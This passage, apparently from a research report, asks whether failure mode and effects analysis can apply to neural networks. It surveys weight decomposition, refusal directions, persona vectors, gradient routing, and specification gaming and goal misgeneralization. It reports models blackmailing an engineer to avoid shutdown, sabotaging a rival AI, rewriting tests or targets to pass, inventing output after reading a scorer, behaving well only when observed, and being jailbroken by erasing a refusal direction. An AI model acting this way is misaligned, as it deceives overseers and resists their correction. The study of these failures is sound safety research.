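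In a 12-layer model, researchers targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they removed the subcomponents specific to one line, the model could no longer complete it but behaved almost identically on other text. They then swapped the write directions between two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The subcomponents were not trained for this kind of change, so the result is stronger evidence than another ablation would be. But this is an easy case, because both lines are short and the model has memorised them.

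The targeted method loses some detail in exchange for this saving. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents for the two Python prompts, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. This is partly because two subcomponents that always work together on the target text can merge into one, even if they have separate functions elsewhere. The choice of text therefore partly determines what counts as a single item.

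A decomposition may also leave backup mechanisms in the catch-all. If either of two mechanisms can do a job, the importance loss is lower when the decomposition marks only one as needed. The worksheet would then have no row for the backup, and it would list a serious effect for losing the marked mechanism even though the backup would take over in the intact model. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer to copy a number in two layers, either of which was sufficient, and their method missed many of the subcomponents involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem with CSS.

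Any mechanism that the target text doesn't trigger ends up in the catch-all. As with SAEs, a developer would therefore already have to suspect deception and know how to provoke it in order to find the mechanism behind it.

### Whether there is one right way to split the weights

VPD gives a fairly stable number of subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied its capacity from half to four times the original, the number in use, by a slightly different definition of use, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Larger SAEs, by contrast, tend to divide their latents more finely.

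However, runs with different random seeds don't produce the same subcomponents. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Two analysts using VPD with different seeds would therefore get worksheets of similar length with substantially different rows.

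Some of this disagreement may be harmless. A mechanism that needs a matrix of rank two or more takes up several subcomponents, and only their sum is meaningful. The same sum can be split in different ways, just as 10 can be 6 + 4 or 7 + 3. An analyst could treat the whole group as one item, but would first have to decide which subcomponents belong together, and VPD's grouping procedure has a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully.

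Results from rival groups raise doubts about whether VPD works on larger models. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one matrix from Gemma 2 2B and one from Qwen3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20 and 22 per cent of the time with VPD's components, and 62 and 57 per cent of the time with components from their own method. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Removing VPD's components also changed a chosen feature no more precisely than removing random ones did. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, left the original VPD out of their comparison of circuits because they could not get it to reproduce single matrices accurately enough.

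These poor results come from tests on single matrices, and VPD needs a lot of tuning, which researchers with a competing method have less reason to do well. Still, the good results for VPD so far come from small models. Cao and colleagues' components are easier to label, but their method is not a straightforward replacement for VPD. They dropped the loss that makes unused components removable in any combination, which is the property that made parameter decomposition attractive for FMEA.

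A network may have no single correct list of components. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network leaves some of its mechanisms unused on each input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. They write that components with all the properties they aim for would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but note that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also think it quite possible that many different decompositions are equally faithful. As with circuits, this would be acceptable in an FMEA only if every decomposition predicted the same effects from the same faults.

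### A causal role without a standard

If a subcomponent passes every test, an analyst knows what it reads, what it writes and when the model depends on it. This suggests that it could fail by responding to the wrong input, staying inactive when it is needed, or writing too strongly or in the wrong direction. But these facts describe the subcomponent's causal role, and, as in Cummins's account of function, a causal role provides no standard for saying that it has malfunctioned.

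VPD uses the original model's output as its reference, as tests of faulty chips use a golden run. In the programming model that cheats by printing the expected answers, a subcomponent that fetched those answers would be causally important whenever the model cheated. Both reconstruction losses would penalise a decomposition that omitted it.

For some rows, a rule from outside the network can supply the standard. An opening angle bracket must be closed by another angle bracket, so an analyst can reasonably write "select the right kind of closing bracket" in the function column for the two bracket subcomponents, and count a round bracket as a failure. Most rows have no such rule. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" to "her" is active on women's names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them apparently scientific. The weights show that it responds to all of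 these, but an analyst would still have to decide which ones it is supposed to respond to.

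## Whether behaviours form separable modules

Developers worry more about the whole model's behaviour than about any one subcomponent. The model might help someone build a weapon, praise a bad business plan or deceive its overseers. An analyst could give each of these behaviours a row in the worksheet and treat it as a behavioural module, meaning a disposition that works as one separable part of the model.

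Refusal has an assigned function, because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and answer the rest. Its failure modes are therefore easy to list: the model answers a harmful request, refuses a harmless one, or begins to refuse and then complies. But nobody decided which part of the network should do the refusing, so refusal has no predefined boundary, whereas attention heads have a boundary but no assigned function.

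Flattery and misaligned personas fit the item column less well because nobody wants a model to have them. An analyst would have to write the wanted behaviour in the function column, perhaps "assess the user's work honestly", and list flattery as a failure mode.

### A direction for refusal

Refusal at first appeared to be a small, separable component. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a direction. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga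 could be dangerous.

These interventions reproduce two of the failure modes and show their effect on the whole system, evidence that most candidates for a row lack. But the direction is more like the wire that carries the compressor's shutdown signal than like the relay. Cutting the wire keeps the motor running and putting a voltage on it stops the motor, but neither test shows what triggers the signal. In a transformer, many parts can write to the same direction and many later parts can read it.

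Later work has also made the boundary less clear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. An analyst would want separate rows for harmfulness and refusal, just as the compressor has separate rows for the temperature sensor and the relay.

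*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, although the safety-related directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's SAE analysis suggests this is because all the refusals share a core of latents, while each kind also has its own latents that affect its style. Refusal would therefore take up 11 rows in an FMEA table if the analyst counted directions, but might take up only one if the analyst counted effects.

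A refusal feature can also contribute to wrong answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. The model still answered, but often picked the wrong letter. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option, and countering that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The researchers present this work as preliminary. If it holds up, an FMEA row for refusal needs to include a failure mode in which the model appears to help but gives a false answer.

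### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. If behaviours were separable modules, fine-tuning on one of them should leave the others roughly as they were. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that this expectation can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. When they then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

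The control experiments are more informative about boundaries. In one, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but at the request of a user who needed it for a computer security class, and fine-tuning on those examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. In another, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the fine-tuned model was misaligned only when the phrase appeared. How far the change spread thus depended both on what the assistant did in the examples and on what the examples implied about it.

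In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as bad advice about health, law or car repair, can make it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning, and found several latents that seemed to represent personas. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

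This is good evidence that several kinds of bad behaviour share a cause, but weaker evidence that the persona is an item, because developers don't intend the persona to perform any function. Engineers list corrosion as a cause because it can ruin many parts of a compressor. The persona latent probably belongs in the causes column too, and it might also be listed in the detection column as a warning sign.

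Anthropic published a related method the same year in *Persona Vectors*. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues started from a description of a trait, had a language model write prompts that encourage or discourage it, and used the resulting difference in average activations as the trait's vector. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and hallucination in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on various data sets and measured how far each model had moved along each vector. This movement correlated with how strongly the model showed the matching trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

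Movement along one trait's vector also predicted the other traits, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Data chosen to produce one trait often increased another. So a developer can use a sycophancy vector to predict sycophancy, but cannot assume that whatever moved the model along that vector did not also affect its honesty about facts.

### Broad intentions with narrow effects

Safety training, by contrast, often fails to teach the general lesson its examples are meant to convey. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaging a rival AI's work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

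Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations closely resembling the test. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from its training data.

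The researchers got better results from a different data set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the effect of 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on them also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

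Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all the earlier safety training consisted of chat, while the dilemmas involved a model acting on its own with software tools. Claude had learned to behave well in conversation, but this did not carry over fully to tool use, a limit no developer had chosen. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations improved results on the dilemmas, even though the conversations never required the tools. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude.

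Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports the same difficulty more generally, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on dividing models into interpretable components, but has moved most of its effort to work with nearer-term uses, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

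Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So "deception" may well name something that a developer can reduce as a whole. But it would be a separate module only if reducing it also left the other nine failures unchanged.

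Behaviours that spread too far or too little in training are awkward for FMEA because developers find their boundaries only afterwards, by testing, and only where they thought to test. Betley and colleagues trained a model on code, which also changed its opinions about humanity. When Anthropic trained a model for good conduct, the change was mainly in how it behaved in chat. In both cases the developer chose the examples, and the training process determined how far the behaviour extended.

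Earlier training can also move the boundary. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values because they had previously trained on documents describing different principles. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behaved better after the usual safety training if their pretraining data had included more favourable discussion of AI. A worksheet row for honesty could therefore mean something different for the next version of a model, even if the developer repeated the honesty training exactly.

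Developers may get better at predicting these boundaries. The advice data set suggests that examples which include reasons generalise further than examples of correct actions alone. But that is a rule of thumb, and an engineer doesn't need one to know where a relay ends. Developers could instead get that kind of knowledge by fixing the boundary before training.

### Units with labels

A network can be built to pass its information through units that people have named. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2020, the first part of the network estimates a list of human concepts from the input, and the second part receives only those estimates. A model that grades the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays might first estimate concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Labelled training data determines each unit's function, and a doctor who disagrees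 with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes.

The bottleneck models lost a modest amount of accuracy. On the knee task, they did about as well as an ordinary network. When identifying bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour, they got roughly 20 to 24 per cent wrong, compared with about 18 per cent for an ordinary network. Others have since built larger versions, including a 3-billion-parameter model for designing proteins.

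A unit can perform its assigned function and still carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the unit for "grey wings" outputs 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, although their wings are equally grey. The second part of the network can learn to tell the species apart by the second decimal place. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and they used only images of other digits. Neither concept was ever present, so the estimates should have been useless, but a model could still use them to tell odd digits from even ones well above chance.

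Leakage makes the unit's row in the worksheet incomplete. The function column lists "report whether the wings are grey", which the unit does, but its estimate also carries hidden information. If a birdwatcher corrects the estimate to exactly 1, the correction removes that information along with the error, and the final answer may get worse for a reason the worksheet doesn't list. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 reduces the leakage but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

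### Confining what a part can learn

Gradient routing controls what each part learns, and leaves the part free to represent it in any form. In ordinary training, an algorithm works backwards from the model's error and sends every weight a signal about how to change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply that signal by a number that depends on the training example:

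signal at v = Σ α × (signal at u) × (effect of v on u)

Here v is a node in the network, and the sum runs over the nodes u that it feeds. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose v feeds two nodes that would contribute 0.4 and 0.6 to v's signal. Setting α to 0 for the second reduces the signal from 1.0 to 0.4, and setting both to 0 means that this example doesn't change v. The developer can therefore choose which neurons text about viruses will change. The network still uses all its parts to make predictions.

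Cloud and colleagues first tested a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate network given only the second half could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every lower digit. A code learned from only one group of digits normally contains enough information to redraw the other group, so the split was not trivial.

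Cloud and colleagues then routed a single word, "California", to one entry in the vectors of a language model with 303 million parameters. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry, although they had not been routed there. They call this absorption. Once some neurons have learned to predict a kind of text, they also reduce the error on related text, which leaves other neurons less to learn. The behaviour still spreads beyond its examples, as in emergent misalignment, but it tends to collect in a place the developer has chosen. Absorption also helps when labels are incomplete. When some stories about forests were unlabelled, routing removed knowledge of forests from a model trained on children's stories more thoroughly than deleting the labelled stories from the training data did. The model's performance on other stories fell in proportion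 to the amount of data routed.

In the largest model in the study, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and then deleted those neurons. Loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. The module as first built therefore failed the test of a traceable effect, because deleting it damaged the whole model. They then retrained the model briefly on general text, and a little on virology to see whether the knowledge would return. After this, loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

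In one experiment on behaviour rather than knowledge, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when they would see. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when unobserved. Cloud and colleagues gave the network two modules and routed each observed episode to one of them according to where the agent had ended up. Using only the diamond module, the agent did about as well with 5 per cent of squares observed as agents trained by other methods did with six times as much observation. This is the closest example here of a disposition with a boundary set in advance. However, Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic, and a more complicated agent may not behave coherently after a module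 is removed.

### Modules for dangerous knowledge

A successor, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), solves much of the problem with general text. Its method, GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Each module is a small group of extra neurons in every layer. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module, but updates the general weights less often. When it trains on general text, it occasionally switches on a module at random, so that its general performance does not come to depend on which modules are present. A company could then give a vetted laboratory the whole model and give everyone else a version without the virology module.

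In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for four subjects, deleting modules removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering the sensitive text out of the training data. Performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data. The method required one training run instead of the five needed for filtering. In further runs with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results remained close to those of filtering.

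An analyst would also want to know whether the rest of the network contains a hidden backup. Roland and colleagues tested this by retraining the models on the forbidden subject. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training with a method called MaxEnt recovered it almost completely, which suggests that the knowledge had never been removed. The model without its GRAM module resisted relearning about as well as one trained on filtered data.

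Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations, few enough to test one by one. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, left tens of millions of pairs in a much smaller model. With all four modules on, performance on virology was as good as with the virology module alone. Adapters made with LoRA, the light retraining method, matched GRAM in the main tests but interfered with each other when all four were active.

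The separation is still incomplete. Even after removal, larger models do better than smaller ones on the removed subject, presumably because general biology and chemistry help with virology. Roland and colleagues compare each reduced model with a full model of the same size, and by that measure removal improves with scale. But a safety case would have to consider how much the reduced model still knows.

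### Making the parts easier to find

Training can also make a network simpler without deciding what any part is for. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to stay at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. On average the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and some were small enough for a person to follow from input to output.

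Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. For FMEA, a sparse circuit improves on the circuits in GPT-2 small because its boundary is easier to find and its effects are easier to trace, but an analyst still has to infer its function after training, one task at a time.

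### Comparison with an engineered part

The table applies the five requirements to each kind of unit.

| Unit | Agreed boundary | Stated function | Listable failure modes | Traceable effect alone | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Weak; many directions work | Yes | Partly; wrong answers were a surprise | Mostly | Analysts must find it again in each model |
| Persona latent or vector | Depends on the SAE or the prompts | No; nobody wants the trait | No | Partly; traits move together | Shifts with training |
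| Concept unit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weakened by leakage | Good, if the list of concepts stays the same |
| Routed module | Yes | Yes, for a subject | Yes, if its job is to control access | Good in GRAM | Promising across sizes |
| Sparse circuit | Better than in ordinary models | No; inferred afterwards | Partly | Better than in ordinary models | Little evidence |

GRAM's modules come closest to the relay because a developer decides each one's purpose and location before training. The developer could state a module's function as "make knowledge of virology available only when switched on". The military checklist then gives three failures that an engineer can test for: the knowledge is available when the module is off, it is missing when the module is on, or switching the module disrupts something else. If a later version fails a test, the developer can change the module, for example by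 giving it more neurons or freezing the general weights more often, without changing the plan for the other modules.

The worksheet would still have too few rows, because a model with four modules has only five items, the fifth being the general network. That network has no internal divisions, and in the 800-million-parameter experiment it learned from more than 98 per cent of the text. It would contain the model's honesty, its tendency to flatter and any inclination to deceive.

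Building modules for those dispositions would be harder than building one for virology. A developer can recognise virology text by its subject, but would need to know which examples teach a model to deceive, and a reward that encourages cheating is not labelled as such. Absorption might help, since a few labelled examples may be enough to collect the rest. A more immediate obstacle is that developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests after its initial training, and Roland and colleagues list how to do that with a GRAM model as an open question.

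## What specification gaming and goal misgeneralization record

An FMEA starts from parts, but alignment researchers have mostly started from observed failures and sorted them into kinds. The two best-known kinds are specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective in a way the designer did not intend, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers often call both of them failure modes, but every failure mode in an FMEA belongs to an item, and it is not obvious which item these two belong to.

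### A list of loopholes

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of 30 cases of specification gaming. Most came from other people's lists, and anyone could submit more through an online form. Krakovna checked each case against the definition and left out those that were merely surprising. Two years later the list had about 60 entries.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. In another example, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped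 a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

Whether such behaviour is a failure depends on what somebody wanted. A researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given score may regard the flipped block as a success. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that astonished experts and helped beat a champion. They say nobody has an objective way to separate undesirable solutions from brilliant ones.

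OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

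*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, from 2022, calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. If an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, any two rewards that rank behaviours differently are hackable unless one gives every behaviour the same reward. Almost any imperfect reward can therefore be gamed in principle, though an agent may never do so in a particular training run.

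### Reward hacking by language models

When a language model games the reward or the tests that measure its work, researchers usually call it reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, is a good early account of several models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Unlike the boat, these models could identify this as something users would not want, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Explaining what the user wants is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent reward hacking.

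Some cases don't look like cheating. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' answers.

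Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, study models after training. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on some evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model must complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article. In four pairs of open models, the version further trained in reasoning gamed its tasks more often than the version it came from.

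Training a model to have a good character does not seem to prevent the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that versions of an open OpenAI model given this training still learned to hack when rewarded in coding environments that allowed hacking.

### An experiment with two rewards

It is often hard to measure reward hacking because nobody can cheaply check whether the model did the real task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, avoided this difficulty with an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers to reach the target, using each exactly once. Given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, for example, it could write 3 × 7 + 5. One file contains the numbers and the target, another contains a program that tests the answer, and the model can rewrite both. The researchers defined two rewards:

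proxy reward = 1 if the test passes, otherwise 0

true reward = 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, otherwise 0

A run counts as hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. In the example, the model could change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. During reinforcement learning, the model earned the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward.

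When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in this way, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the training on models first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and successful cheats also passed. About 1.2 per cent of the solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks.

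The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were hacking more than 96 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. To check that the hacks in the fine-tuning data caused this behaviour, the researchers made sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. All three small models they tested began hacking latest when fine-tuned on the 5 per cent set.

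The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Both methods count as specification gaming, but an FMEA would need separate rows for them because locking the test file would block only the first.

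### The coin at the end of the level

Specification gaming requires a flaw in the objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a reward with no such flaw. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

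In later tests with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, the reward had been correct, but an agent pursuing the coin would have earned the same reward as one that was only heading right.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

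Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if they placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. More random levels helped further. In a maze game, though, a little variety was not enough. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then in larger and larger regions around that corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

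The researchers also examined two parts of the CoinRun agent separately. The "actor" chooses the moves, while the "critic" predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic is a rare example of a learned part with an assigned function, so an analyst could enter "predicts a high reward at the wall without the coin" as an ordinary failure mode. An analyst who relied on that entry would mispredict the actor's behaviour, since an actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall.

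### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

An agent that gets stuck also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent gets little reward in the new environment *and* still seems to pursue a goal. Formally, its path τ must satisfy, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing one of many possible goals, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a "device", which follows fixed rules without a goal. The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed in a grid. The calculated probability that an agent produced them was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

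*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that does not require reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one, though the system need not represent that goal internally. For example, the researchers showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, so the model always had to ask for their values. Given 6 + 2, it then asked "What's 6?" before answering 8.

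A more practical check is to score the system on the wrong goal it is suspected of pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for a mouse that should find cheese but may have learned to go to a corner. The evaluation gives a point for reaching the corner, although training never did. The results suggest that agents with low cheese scores could still reach the corner, so they had kept their ability to navigate.

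Language models can misgeneralize much as the CoinRun agent did. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, so every rewarded answer was right. On new questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent right, compared with 82 per cent without this training. Some larger Qwen2.5 models largely avoided the shortcut.

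Some models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right answer and then chose a wrong option on 66 per cent of the questions, according to another language model that judged the answers. A simple check of the final number in its reasoning found this on only 19 per cent. The habit could also spread to other subjects. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was A and never when it was B.

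### One case under two headings

Shah and colleagues explain the difference between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization by distinguishing what the designers wanted, what they rewarded, and what the system did.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Finish the race | Get the coin |
| Rewarded | Hitting targets | Getting the coin |
| Done | Hitting targets | Running to the end of the level |

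Specification gaming occurs when designers reward something other than what they wanted, and goal misgeneralization occurs when the system does something other than what they rewarded. Langosco and colleagues point out that the boat still scores highly on its training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on its training reward once the coin has moved. An analyst can test for this difference.

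This works well for simple games, but the answer depends on what counts as the objective. Shah and colleagues mean the function that scores the system's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" more broadly and include the choice of training environment. Under that broader definition, 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place could count as a misspecified task, which would make CoinRun a case of specification gaming. Mishra and colleagues describe their result as goal misgeneralization but use "reward hacking" in their title.

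Researchers have also put a medical case under both headings. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, because some hospitals had sicker patients. Shah and colleagues say one can see this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital, while Rogero calls it reward hacking. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) brings the two ideas even closer by defining reward hacking in terms of a proxy that leads to worse results outside some reference range of behaviour.

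Behaviour alone does not always show whether a failure is specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have wrongly extended a habit of giving informative answers to them, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and if they preferred such advice, the objective itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. An analyst would need the training records to classify it.

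### The boat race entered three ways

Authors also disagree about which column of an FMEA these failures belong in, though they do not put it in those terms. OpenAI describes misspecifying the reward as the failure mode in the boat race. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as the behaviour that results from misspecification, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call that behaviour a failure mode. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a badly specified goal and goal misgeneralization among the ways misalignment can arise, which makes them causes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, lists the main cause of the boat race as "AI" and its timing as "post-deployment", although the agent was part of OpenAI's research.

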